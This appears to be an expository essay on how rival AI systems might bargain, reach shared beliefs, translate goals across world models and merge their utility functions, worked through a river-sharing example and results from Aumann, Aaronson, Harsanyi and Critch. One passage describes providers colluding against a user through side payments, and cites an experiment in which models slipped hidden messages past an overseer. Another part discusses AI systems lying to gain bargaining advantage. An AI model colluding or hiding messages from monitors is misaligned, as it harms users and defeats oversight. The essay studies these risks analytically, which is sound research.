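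Competition between providers helps the user only if the providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, where the two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer passes off half the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

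There is some evidence that a mixture of imperfect AIs can match a person's values better than any one of them. Collina and colleagues rephrased a prompt to create 100 AI personas and had them rate films. The best weighted mixture matched average human ratings with about 71 per cent less squared error than the best single persona, though a plain average of the personas did worse than the best single one. Mixtures of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

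A mixture cannot cancel out a bias shared by all the providers. If every medical AI favoured expensive drugs, so would every weighted average of them. This matters because Zhang and colleagues found that today's language models cluster at the edge of the range of human values, and because the pressures Miller and colleagues describe would make systems more alike. The condition also fails for the third country on the river. Systems A and B each aim to get more water for their own country, so any weighted average of their goals favours taking water from the country downstream.

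Collusion also weakens the guarantee, because the proof covers only providers that change their behaviour one at a time. The condition still offers some protection against a group. If it holds exactly, anything that harms Alice also lowers the weighted average of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider must lose. That provider would have reason to tell Alice the truth instead of colluding, but the others could pay it to keep quiet. Suppose Alice's utility is 80 per cent provider 1's and 20 per cent provider 2's, and a scheme lowers provider 1's utility by 0.1 and raises provider 2's by 0.3. Alice's utility falls by 0.02. If provider 2 makes a payment worth 0.2 to provider 1, both providers end up 0.1 better off.

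Alice might not notice such a scheme. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages to another model past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and the much older GPT-2 could not do it.

The theorem does not apply if the systems can fight. Collina and colleagues assumed that providers can only talk to Alice, who then chooses the action herself. They called their analysis highly stylised, since it also requires her to make the best possible use of what she learns. A and B could bypass their clients' choices by seizing a dam or cutting off a canal. A farmer who distrusts the system that runs the dam can get advice from another system, but will still receive only the water that the dam releases.

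## Can rival systems come to share one model of the world?

Systems A and B had 20 units of water to bargain over because both put A's chance of winning a fight at 0.6. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. The winner of a fight gets 80 units, so A expects $0.8 \times 80 = 64$ and B expects $0.6 \times 80 = 48$, which add up to 112. The river carries only 100 units, so no deal can give both systems as much as they expect from fighting.

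If they shared any single estimate $p$ of A's chance, their expectations would add up to

$$80p + 80(1-p) = 80,$$

and they would again have 20 units to bargain over. The estimate wouldn't even have to be right. If both were wrong about the odds, one side might get less than it could have won by fighting, but neither would know this, and both would prefer the deal.

They don't have to agree exactly either. Let $p_A$ be A's estimate of its chance of winning and $p_B$ be B's estimate of its own. Both prefer some deal to fighting if $80(p_A + p_B) < 100$, or $p_A + p_B < 1.25$. The two can be overconfident by almost 0.25 in total and still make a deal, though every 0.05 of overconfidence narrows the range of acceptable deals by 4 units. A less destructive war would leave less room for error. If fighting wasted only 5 units, a combined overconfidence of just over 0.05 would rule out a deal.

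### Why honest systems should agree

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior must now give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

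To see how this could work, suppose A and B have each tested their own weapons in secret. Each side's weapons are equally likely to be strong or weak, and both systems know how A's chance of winning depends on the results:

| | B's weapons are strong | B's weapons are weak |
|---|---|---|
| A's weapons are strong | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A's weapons are weak | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both sides' weapons turn out to be strong, but each side knows only its own result. A averages 0.6 and 0.9 and puts its chance of winning at 0.75. B averages 0.6 and 0.3 and puts A's chance at 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for itself. A expects 60 units from a fight and B expects 44. The total of 104 is more than they have to divide, so they can't make a deal.

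Now A announces its estimate of 0.75. B can tell that A's weapons are strong, because A would have said 0.45 if they were weak. B changes its estimate to 0.6 and announces it. A can then tell that B's weapons are strong too, because otherwise B would have said 0.9. Both estimates are now 0.6, and the 20 units are available again without either system having had to describe its weapons.

Aumann's proof relies on the fact that an average stays the same however you group the things you are averaging. The systems' common knowledge leaves open a set of possibilities, which A sorts into groups whose members it can't tell apart. If A's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number, $p$, in every group, so the average over all the possibilities is also $p$. B sorts the same possibilities into different groups, but its estimate is $q$ in every one, so the average is also $q$. Both systems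 use the same prior, so these averages are equal, and $p = q$. In the example, A's estimate of 0.75 was not common knowledge at the start, because B thought A's weapons might be weak.

### How long agreement would take

Two systems with a lot of private information might need to talk for an absurdly long time before they agreed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, suspected this when he began studying the question, but found that it was wrong. He considered two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates, and asked how many messages they need before their estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except with probability $\delta$. The answer is at most

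$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2},$$

however much the agents know. For the river, it is enough if A's and B's estimates of A's chance are within about 0.25 of each other. If they want a 95 per cent chance of getting that close, then $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and they need at most 320 messages.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. Each message that leaves the agents too far apart raises this average by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. No estimate can exceed 1, so neither can the average, and this limits the number of messages. Aaronson also showed that the agents can send "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, to describe how their estimates compare with that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation. His proof allows for up to 3,072 times as many of these messages, but A and B would still exchange only about 250 kilobytes, the size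 of a small photograph.

This conversation would be very different from most human arguments. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 per cent. She should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90. Likewise, when A announces 0.75, it expects B to reply with either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability, which average 0.75.

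Working out what each message implies may be much harder than sending it. Aaronson described a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate the ideal conversation, but the time it takes grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is about 33 million for the river. He accepted that this was impractical but expected others to improve on it. If agents announce the action they expect to be best instead of a probability, they may need to exchange arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in simple games (*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, 2026).

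Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Suppose a valley will flood if exactly one of two gates is open. A can see one gate, B can see the other, and each gate is equally likely to be open or closed. Whichever position its gate is in, each system puts the chance of a flood at one half. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although between them they have enough information to know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, each side's information must be less useful to someone who already has the other side's. The gate example fails this condition because seeing one gate is useless until you know about the other. A mistaken agreement could still prevent a war, but to manage the river well, A and B would need to share their measurements as well as their conclusions. This is a reason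 to pool whole models, as Hibbard suggested.

### Where a shared prior would come from

After finding that agreement need not take long, Aaronson looked for another reason that honest people keep disagreeing. He concluded that the assumption of a shared prior was "fundamentally misguided".

He took the case for a shared prior seriously. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as different teachers, and before that they had the same prior. If you keep going back, the difference may come down to genes, and it's hard to justify confidence in an opinion that you would not hold if your genes were different. A similar argument might persuade A and B. If A learned that its confidence in its own weapons began with a setting that an engineer chose, it would have some reason to doubt that confidence. But A still wouldn't know which prior to use instead.

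Rival systems could adopt a prior that favours simple explanations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives each candidate model $q$ a prior of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program that describes it. Aaronson objected to a similar prior because a program's length depends on the programming language. If a model in which system A wins is 3 bits shorter in A's language than in system B's, A will give it $2^3 = 8$ times as much prior weight as B does, although both follow the same rule. The systems could agree on one language, but each would have a reason to argue for the language that made its own side look stronger.

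Even a shared prior may not be enough for the systems to agree. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2015) points out four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. In practice, each system would also need to trust the other's reasoning. Suppose A suspects that B's builders made it overconfident. When B replies with 0.6, A may blame overconfidence instead of concluding that B's weapons are strong. A's estimate then stays at 0.75, and the range of possible deals is 8 units wide instead of 20.

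A would also need a good idea of what B might know, and B's mind may be as complex as A's. Aaronson left open how two minds of the same size could each contain a model of the other. He thought this problem might matter less in practice, because only a small part of each mind would be relevant to any one question.

### Facts that each side gains by hiding

Aumann's result is about honest agents, but A and B are bargaining over water, which can give them a reason to lie. Suppose A's weapons are weak and B's are strong, so A's chance of winning a fight is 0.3. If B knows this, the deals that both prefer to fighting give A between 24 and 44 units. If A falsely announces an estimate of 0.75 and B believes it, B will think that both sides are strong, and the range moves to between 48 and 68. If they always settle on the middle of the range, A gets 34 units by telling the truth and 58 by lying.

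As with the secret weapon, B therefore can't rely on what A says, even when it is true. If both sides' weapons are strong and neither system believes the other, they keep their original estimates, which add up to an impossible 104 units. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Andrew Critch, 2017) raises a similar problem for two parties negotiating over an AI system they will share. Each has an incentive to exaggerate what it could get without a deal, because the other may then give it more influence over the system.

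Proof would remove the need for trust, but some advantages last only while they are secret. Suppose A has found a flaw in the software that controls B's dams. This raises A's chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.9, and its expected payoff from 48 units to 72. If A proves its advantage by showing B the flaw, B will fix it and A's expected payoff will fall back to 48.

Sometimes a side can lose just because it has a way to prove something. When B thought A probably had no secret weapon, it offered 48 units instead of 72. If B puts the chance of the weapon at 60 per cent, offering 72 still leaves it with 28, but offering 48 leaves it with an average of only

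$$0.4 \times 52 + 0.6 \times 8 = 25.6.$$

B therefore offers 72 units, which A gets even if it has no weapon. If A becomes able to prove that it has the weapon without making the weapon useless, B may come to expect proof whenever A is armed and take silence to mean that A is unarmed. An unarmed A then gets 48 units instead of 72, while an armed A still gets 72.

Other outcomes are possible, because an armed A gains nothing from the proof and might not bother to give it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows more generally that a party that can disclose evidence may be worse off in some equilibria than if it could not. A system might therefore prefer not to develop ways of proving its strength, even though they would make war less likely in other situations.

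### Buying and checking information

One remedy is what Critch called information trade, in which one party might give up some influence over the shared system in exchange for what the other knows. Critch's main results assume that each party already knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its mind. He thought this unrealistic if one party has seen things that the other hasn't.

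On the river, B might have rainfall records that show whether the next few years will be dry. A is considering building a reservoir, which would use 10 units of water and save 16 if the years are dry, but none otherwise. A puts the chance of dry years at one half, so building now would bring an average net gain of $0.5 \times 16 - 10 = -2$ units, and A does better not to build. With B's records, A could choose to build only if the years will be dry, for an average net gain of $0.5 \times (16 - 10) = 3$ units. A should therefore be willing to give B up to 3 units of water for the records.

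Rainfall records are fairly easy to sell, because A's gain from them need not hurt B. The flaw in B's dams is harder to sell, because whatever B gains by fixing it, A loses in bargaining power. Information like this is worth trading only if the trade prevents a war, and the payment has to come from the 20 units the war would waste. The price is also hard to agree on, because B can't tell what the information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has no further reason to pay.

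B could get around this by promising in advance to pay according to what it finds. For example, B could promise A 82 units if an inspection confirms that A's chance of winning is 0.9, and 58 units if it turns out to be 0.6. If the flaw is real, B keeps 18 units, compared with the 8 it could expect from a war. But B could fix the flaw after the inspection and refuse to pay, so the promise must be binding.

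A neutral program could make this less risky by examining A's evidence and reporting only the odds. B would learn that A had an advantage but not what it was. However, both systems would have to check that the program was neutral. Even asking for an inspection would give B a reason to search its own defences, and B might find the flaw before the program finished.

Cryptography can stop A and B from changing their reports on their weapons after reading each other's. In a commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines mathematically, one party sends a message that fixes a statement without revealing it, and later sends a key that reveals it. A and B could each send a report this way, and exchange keys only after both messages had arrived. The reports could still be false, so somebody would have to compare them with the weapons. The scheme also hides a report only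 from a reader with limited computing power, and cryptographers assume without proof that secure schemes exist. A superintelligent rival might discover that this assumption is wrong.

### Translating goals into a new model

If A and B overcome these problems and decide to pool everything they know, they may not have to do it in words. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of how AI models use internal representations, describes ways for agents to pass these representations directly to each other, even if their designs differ. Those agents are working together, and a rival would have more reason to fear that a message it could not fully interpret was meant to mislead it. But even if B gave A a complete and honest copy of its model of the world, A might no longer know how to apply its own goals.

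A system's utility function may refer to things in its model of the world. Hibbard favoured this arrangement because a system whose utility depends only on its observations could get a perfect score by faking them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the system first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Its designers can't know in advance exactly what the model will contain, so they describe what they care about and leave the system to find it. In one example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The system has to find matches in its model for John Smith and for his health. If it can't, it may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find them.

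A goal that worked in A's old model may therefore stop working in the shared one. Suppose A wants to deliver as much water as possible to its country's farms, and gets the concept of salt from B's model. A's goal doesn't specify how to value salty water. If A values every unit of water equally, B could give it the saltiest water in the river, and A would consider this a good deal even though the water would kill the crops.

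*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in its model. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and it would then need another way to define its goal.

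De Blanc's solution is a map from the new model to the old one. For each new state $s$, the map gives a probability $\phi(t \mid s)$ that it corresponds to the old state $t$. The utility of the new state is then an average over the old ones:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find a good map, a computer translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back with a second map. It adjusts both maps to bring the result as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also tries to make the two models predict the same observations.

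De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position corresponded to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, the new middle position would have had a utility of about 0.5. We can't tell from the old goal whether its designers would have wanted this.

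De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires both models to have the same set of possible observations and actions, which would be a problem if A and B had different instruments. His program sometimes produced different maps from different starting points. A single agent could choose the map that scored best, but A and B might disagree about how to score them, and each could argue for a map that gave its country more water.

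The method wouldn't solve the salt problem either. The old model records only volumes, so a map would probably treat a unit of salty water as an ordinary unit. A would have to go back to the farmers to find out what salty water is worth to them. Hibbard's later design, in which simulated people rate possible futures, offers a way to do this, as long as A can still identify the farmers in the shared model.

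A more recent approach is to look for concepts that are certain to survive the change. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but use different hidden quantities to explain them. It gives conditions that guarantee a translation from one agent's quantities to the other's, even if they hold only approximately. Roughly, a quantity must be detectable from separate parts of what the agents observe and account for what those parts have in common. The saltiness of the river could meet both conditions, because each of several wells would reveal it and it would explain why their readings rise and fall together.

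A and B would have to agree on their predictions before they could rely on this result, so it doesn't remove the problems of different priors and dishonest reports. It also covers only concepts that meet the conditions. For example, farmers may want to keep the river as their grandparents knew it, which no group of instruments measures. A would then have to ask the farmers what they would accept instead, and explain the choices using a model they might not understand.

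## How can two utility functions be combined into one?

Suppose systems A and B have pooled everything they know and now agree on the odds of every outcome. They still serve different countries, so they still rank the outcomes differently, and to pursue one goal they need a single ranking. The obvious approach is to add their two utility functions together, perhaps giving one side more weight than the other. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group has no other option if it meets three conditions:

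- Each member compares gambles by their expected utility.
- The group does the same, using the same probabilities as its members.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also finds it better, the group finds it better too.

For A and B, the common utility function must then be

$$U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B,$$

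apart from an added constant that makes no difference to any choice. The weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are positive numbers, and the theorem says nothing about how large they should be.

### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Apples come somewhere in between for Ann, and strawberries do for Bob. Compare two ways of tossing a coin:

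| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them cares which toss they face, so the group can't care either. If two coconuts have a utility of 0 for the group, then

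$$\tfrac12 U(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12 U(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 U(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Doubling both sides shows that the group's utility for giving both people their fruit is the sum of its utilities for giving each person theirs alone. If Bob always gets a coconut, only Ann's preferences matter, so the group must value her apple in proportion to her own utility for it. Suppose both people have a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. If each person has a weight of one half, the group's utility for the apple and strawberry together is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$.

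A group that cares about equality might object to this. With shared luck, Ann and Bob both do well or both do badly, but with opposite luck, exactly one of them gets a coconut. Harsanyi's conditions don't allow the group to prefer shared luck on grounds of equality. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the egalitarian objections to John Rawls and Amartya Sen, and credits Peter Diamond with extending them to gambles.

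Hibbard's correction for the worst off, such as taking the square root of each rating, departs from a weighted sum and can lead a system to choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose people's ratings also reflect which gambles they would accept, and everyone prefers a coin toss between the best future (1) and the worst (0) to a certain future rated 0.49. The coin toss is worth 0.5 on average. Taking square roots raises 0.49 to 0.7 but leaves the coin toss at 0.5, so the system would choose the certain future against everyone's wishes. Someone might accept this for the sake of the worst off, but two systems negotiating a merger would have little reason to agree to a rule that sometimes picks an outcome both consider worse.

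The combined utility function may not need to satisfy the unanimity condition exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proved that if a group's violations of unanimity never exceed a certain size, its utility function stays within half that size of a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

### Weights mean nothing without a scale

Rescaling a system's utilities doesn't change its choices, but it changes what a weight means. If A counted its water in units, B counted in tenths of a unit, and they agreed to equal weights, a unit of water in B's country would count ten times as much as a unit in A's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that you can build the weights into the scales and write the group's utility as an unweighted sum. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many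 people, therefore picks a particular utility function for each person before adding the functions up.

A natural way to fix the scales is to set each side's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, much as Hibbard limits people's ratings. Mongin and Pivato call the resulting sum relative utilitarian, and list several theorems that lead to it or something similar. But the scale depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the list contains only divisions of the river, so that for each country having no water is 0, having all of it is 1, and each unit is worth 0.01. A then points out that its capital could flood, and that this would be as much worse than having no water as having no water is than having the whole river. If the flood is added to the list, it becomes A's 0, no water becomes 0.5, and the whole river stays at 1. Each unit of water is then worth only 0.005 to A but still 0.01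 to B, so with equal weights a merged system would send all the water to B. A could avoid this by keeping quiet about the flood, but then the common utility function would not protect the capital.

Harsanyi had another argument that would settle both the scales and the weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer compares gambles by expected utility, they will want to maximise the average of everyone's utilities. This requires comparing being a farmer in A's country with being a farmer in B's. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this fully, because an observer may be unable to adopt everything that shapes another person's preferences. Alice could perhaps adopt some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's tastes, but not all of them. A superintelligent system with a detailed model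 of each farmer might get closer. But A and B are bargaining for their own countries, and a system that expects to win a war has little reason to accept the weights of an observer who could be anyone.

### Deals that a weighted sum won't choose

Even after A and B fix their scales, there may be no weights that give them the deal they want. Suppose they want to split the river 58 to 42, which is halfway between the worst deals each would accept instead of fighting. Each unit of water is worth the same to whichever country gets it. If A's weight is $w$, B's is $1-w$, and A gets $x$ units, the common utility is

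$$wx + (1-w)(100-x) = 100(1-w) + (2w-1)x.$$

If $w$ is more than one half, the weighted sum rises with $x$, so A gets the whole river. If $w$ is less than one half, B gets it. If the weights are equal, every split scores 50 and the merged system has no reason to choose one over another. No weight makes it prefer a 58–42 split. B expects 32 units from a fight, so it would turn down a merger that left it with none.

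The problem disappears if water is worth less to a country the more it already has. Suppose each country's utility is the logarithm of its water, so that every doubling is worth the same. The common utility is then

$$w\ln x + (1-w)\ln(100-x).$$

An extra unit adds about $w/x$ to this total if it goes to A, and $(1-w)/(100-x)$ if it goes to B. The total is highest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at $x = 100w$. A weight of 0.58 therefore gives A 58 units.

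The shape of a utility function also describes a party's attitude to risk. A country whose utility is linear in water would be indifferent between 50 units for certain and an even chance of the whole river or nothing. A country with a logarithmic utility would reject any gamble that might leave it with no water. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi's theorem ties a group's attitude to inequality to its attitude to risk. The merged system would share the water if its clients disliked gambling with it, and would give it all to one side if they didn't mind. Sen objected that the utilities the theorem adds up needn't be proportional to people's well-being.

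Critch also noticed that a weighted sum can fail to select a particular deal, and suggested altering the utility functions slightly so that they curve. For example, A and B could each subtract $x^2/10{,}000$ from the value of $x$ units of water, so that the whole river is worth 99 instead of 100. A weight of 0.5008 would then give A 58 units. But a weight of 0.5051 would give it the whole river, so a tiny error in setting the scales could leave one country with no water.

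### A lottery before the merger

The problem can also arise when the parties' goals are all or nothing. In an example from Dai, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both can fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

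Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a merged AI that gives their goals equal weight. It would have a 0.9 chance of success if it made paperclips and a 0.8 chance if it made staples, so it would make paperclips, and the staple AI would get nothing. If the staple AI could work this out beforehand, it would refuse to merge. Any difference between the two chances, however small, would have the same effect.

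Tossing a coin would be fairer, but the merged AI would choose paperclips instead. Under its utility function, an even chance of pursuing either goal has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85$, which is less than the 0.9 expected from making paperclips. A lottery can never have a higher expected utility than its best prize. Dai took this as a sign that standard decision theory, which describes the choices of individuals, may be the wrong guide for an AI that represents a group.

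The two AIs can get around this by tossing the coin before they merge and building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The paperclip AI then has a 0.45 chance of achieving its goal and the staple AI has a 0.40 chance, and both are better off than if they had each converted half the universe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) allows lotteries like this, in which the machine chooses at random between complete plans at the start, as long as it sticks to the chosen plan afterwards.

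This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem. If the paperclip goal had a weight of 8/17 and the staple goal 9/17, the merged AI would value both plans equally and would be just as willing to make paperclips outright as to toss a coin. The weighted sum permits the lottery but doesn't require it, so the AIs would have to agree on the lottery separately.

A and B could also use a lottery. If A had a 58 per cent chance of winning the whole river, it would expect 58 units and B would expect 42. Systems with linear utilities would value this lottery as much as the 58 to 42 split. The farmers of the losing country would probably see it very differently, and their system would have a strong reason to back out of the deal.

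### When the systems disagree about the facts

So far A and B have shared one model of the world. Dai also described a merger that fails because the two sides have different beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3, and could spend the dollar on something else worth 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ from trying its guess, which is better than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it will give each guess a 45 per cent chance of being right. Trying either guess would be worth only $0.45 \times 3 = 1.35$, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

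Critch's theorem shows what two parties could build if they want one machine to act for both of them. Each party has its own utility function and its own beliefs, and keeps those beliefs despite knowing what the other believes. The parties want a plan that specifies what the machine will do after anything it might observe, and that is Pareto optimal when each party judges it by its own beliefs.

The proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose between plans at random. Because of this, if you plot what each party expects from every possible plan, the points form a shape without dents. Every Pareto optimal plan lies on the edge of this shape, and for every point on that edge there are weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that make it the highest-scoring plan, or one of several that tie. The score is

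$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A] + w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A[U_A]$ is what A expects to get according to A's beliefs, and $\mathbb{E}_B[U_B]$ is what B expects according to B's.

Critch then imagined that somebody tosses a biased coin before the machine starts and hides the result. With probability $w_A$, the coin lands on A's side, which means that the world works as A believes and the right goal is A's. Otherwise, the same is true of B. A machine that tried to do as well as possible in this imaginary world would maximise exactly the score above. It would also treat everything it observed as evidence about the coin. If A had predicted an observation better than B, the machine would become more confident that the coin had landed on A's side, and so would give more weight to A's goal.

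So after it makes observations $o$, the machine should choose the action that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A \mid o] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B \mid o],$$

where $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that A and B gave to those observations beforehand, given the machine's actions. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that party, and gives more weight over time to whichever party's beliefs predict better. The coin is only a mathematical device. Critch found it a bit unnatural to take it literally, because it makes the question of whose goals are right depend on whose predictions are right.

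Suppose that in Dai's example, whoever opens the safe keeps the contents. A machine built this way would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it. It would value each attempt at 2.7 and try both combinations, so the AIs could merge without either giving up its attempt.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Alice and Bob could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. The table compares this bet with cutting the cake in half.

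| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Each would expect if both thought red and green equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Both prefer the bet because each expects to win it. Critch's formula produces this bet when Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Giving the whole cake to Alice scores $0.45 \times 30 = 13.5$, while cutting it in half scores $0.45 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 20 = 10$.

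A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is below one third, it gives the whole cake to Bob whatever the colour. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

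If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would give every observation the same probability, and the ratio between their weights would never change. Critch's formula would then reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum. They would also no longer want to bet. With both colours equally likely, the bet would give each an average of 15, less than the 20 from half a cake. Both prefer the bet only if each is more than two thirds sure of winning, so a small disagreement about the colour would not be enough.

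This is another reason for Hibbard's systems to pool their models of the world before they negotiate over goals. If they succeed, a fixed weighted sum can serve as their common utility function. Otherwise, the deal they consider best may not be a utility function over outcomes, because the merged system's goals will depend on whose predictions came true.

On the river, the weights could shift a long way. Suppose again that A starts 90 per cent sure that the river is drying up, while B starts 90 per cent sure that it is stable. The chance of a dry year is 0.8 if the river is drying up and 0.4 if it isn't. A therefore expects a dry year with probability

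$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76,$$

and the same calculation for B gives 0.44. Each year the merged system sees whether the year is dry and then divides the water. If both countries have logarithmic utilities that add up over the years, A's share of the water will equal its current weight, which starts at 0.58. After one dry year it becomes

$$\frac{0.58 \times 0.76}{0.58 \times 0.76 + 0.42 \times 0.44} \approx 0.70.$$

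After one wet year it would have been 0.37.

After four dry years in a row, A's country would receive 89 per cent of the water. By then B would also think the river was probably drying up, but updating its belief would not restore the weight it had lost. Farmers in B's country would face a drought with 11 per cent of the river because of what their system once believed about rainfall. Critch and Russell warn that a contract like this succeeds only if both sides still honour it after they know who has won. They hope that plans both sides find attractive will persuade nations to share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

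### Are the gains from these bets real?

Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 27 from their bet, or 54 in total, but the bet can give them at most 30 in total, when one of them gets the whole cake. Cutting the cake in half would give them a total of 40. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016), written in 1997, argues that a society shouldn't have to follow a unanimous preference if people hold it for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

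A and B were in this position when A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.6. A expected 64 units from a fight and B expected 48, so both would have preferred fighting to a 58 to 42 split. A merged system that respected this shared preference would have to start a war that wasted 20 units of water. With equal weights and linear utilities, Critch's formula would also rank the war above any peaceful split, because fighting scores $0.5 \times 64 + 0.5 \times 48 = 56$ and every split scores 50.

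A bet that didn't waste any water would score higher under the formula. If A and B both trusted a simulation of the war and gave the whole river to the simulated winner, A would expect 80 units and B would expect 60, so both would prefer this to fighting. Together they would still expect more water than the river holds, but the deal would prevent a real war. If overconfident systems would otherwise fight, allowing them to bet could save lives, even though one side's expected gain wasn't real.

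A merged system can't avoid the problem by compromising between Alice's and Bob's beliefs. Suppose the merged robot had to assign a single probability to the cake being red. If a choice affected only Alice, Bob wouldn't care about the outcome, so unanimity would require the robot to follow her preferences and use a probability of 0.9. If a choice affected only Bob, it would have to use 0.1. No single number meets both requirements, so the robot would have to give either Alice or Bob no weight.

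Economists have proved several general versions of this result since 1979. If a group has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and always respects unanimity, it can give weight to every member's tastes only if all members share beliefs. Mongin and Pivato consider the failure of Harsanyi's theorem under differing beliefs a serious challenge to any use of it, because people usually have different beliefs. Critch's machine avoids the impossibility only because it keeps both parties' beliefs instead of combining them into one set.

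Systems might have more room to agree if they used ranges of probabilities. A system would then consider one plan at least as good as another only if the first plan's expected utility was at least as high for every probability in the range. According to an earlier theorem by Danan and colleagues, such a group can respect unanimity and give weight to every member if their ranges share at least one set of probabilities.

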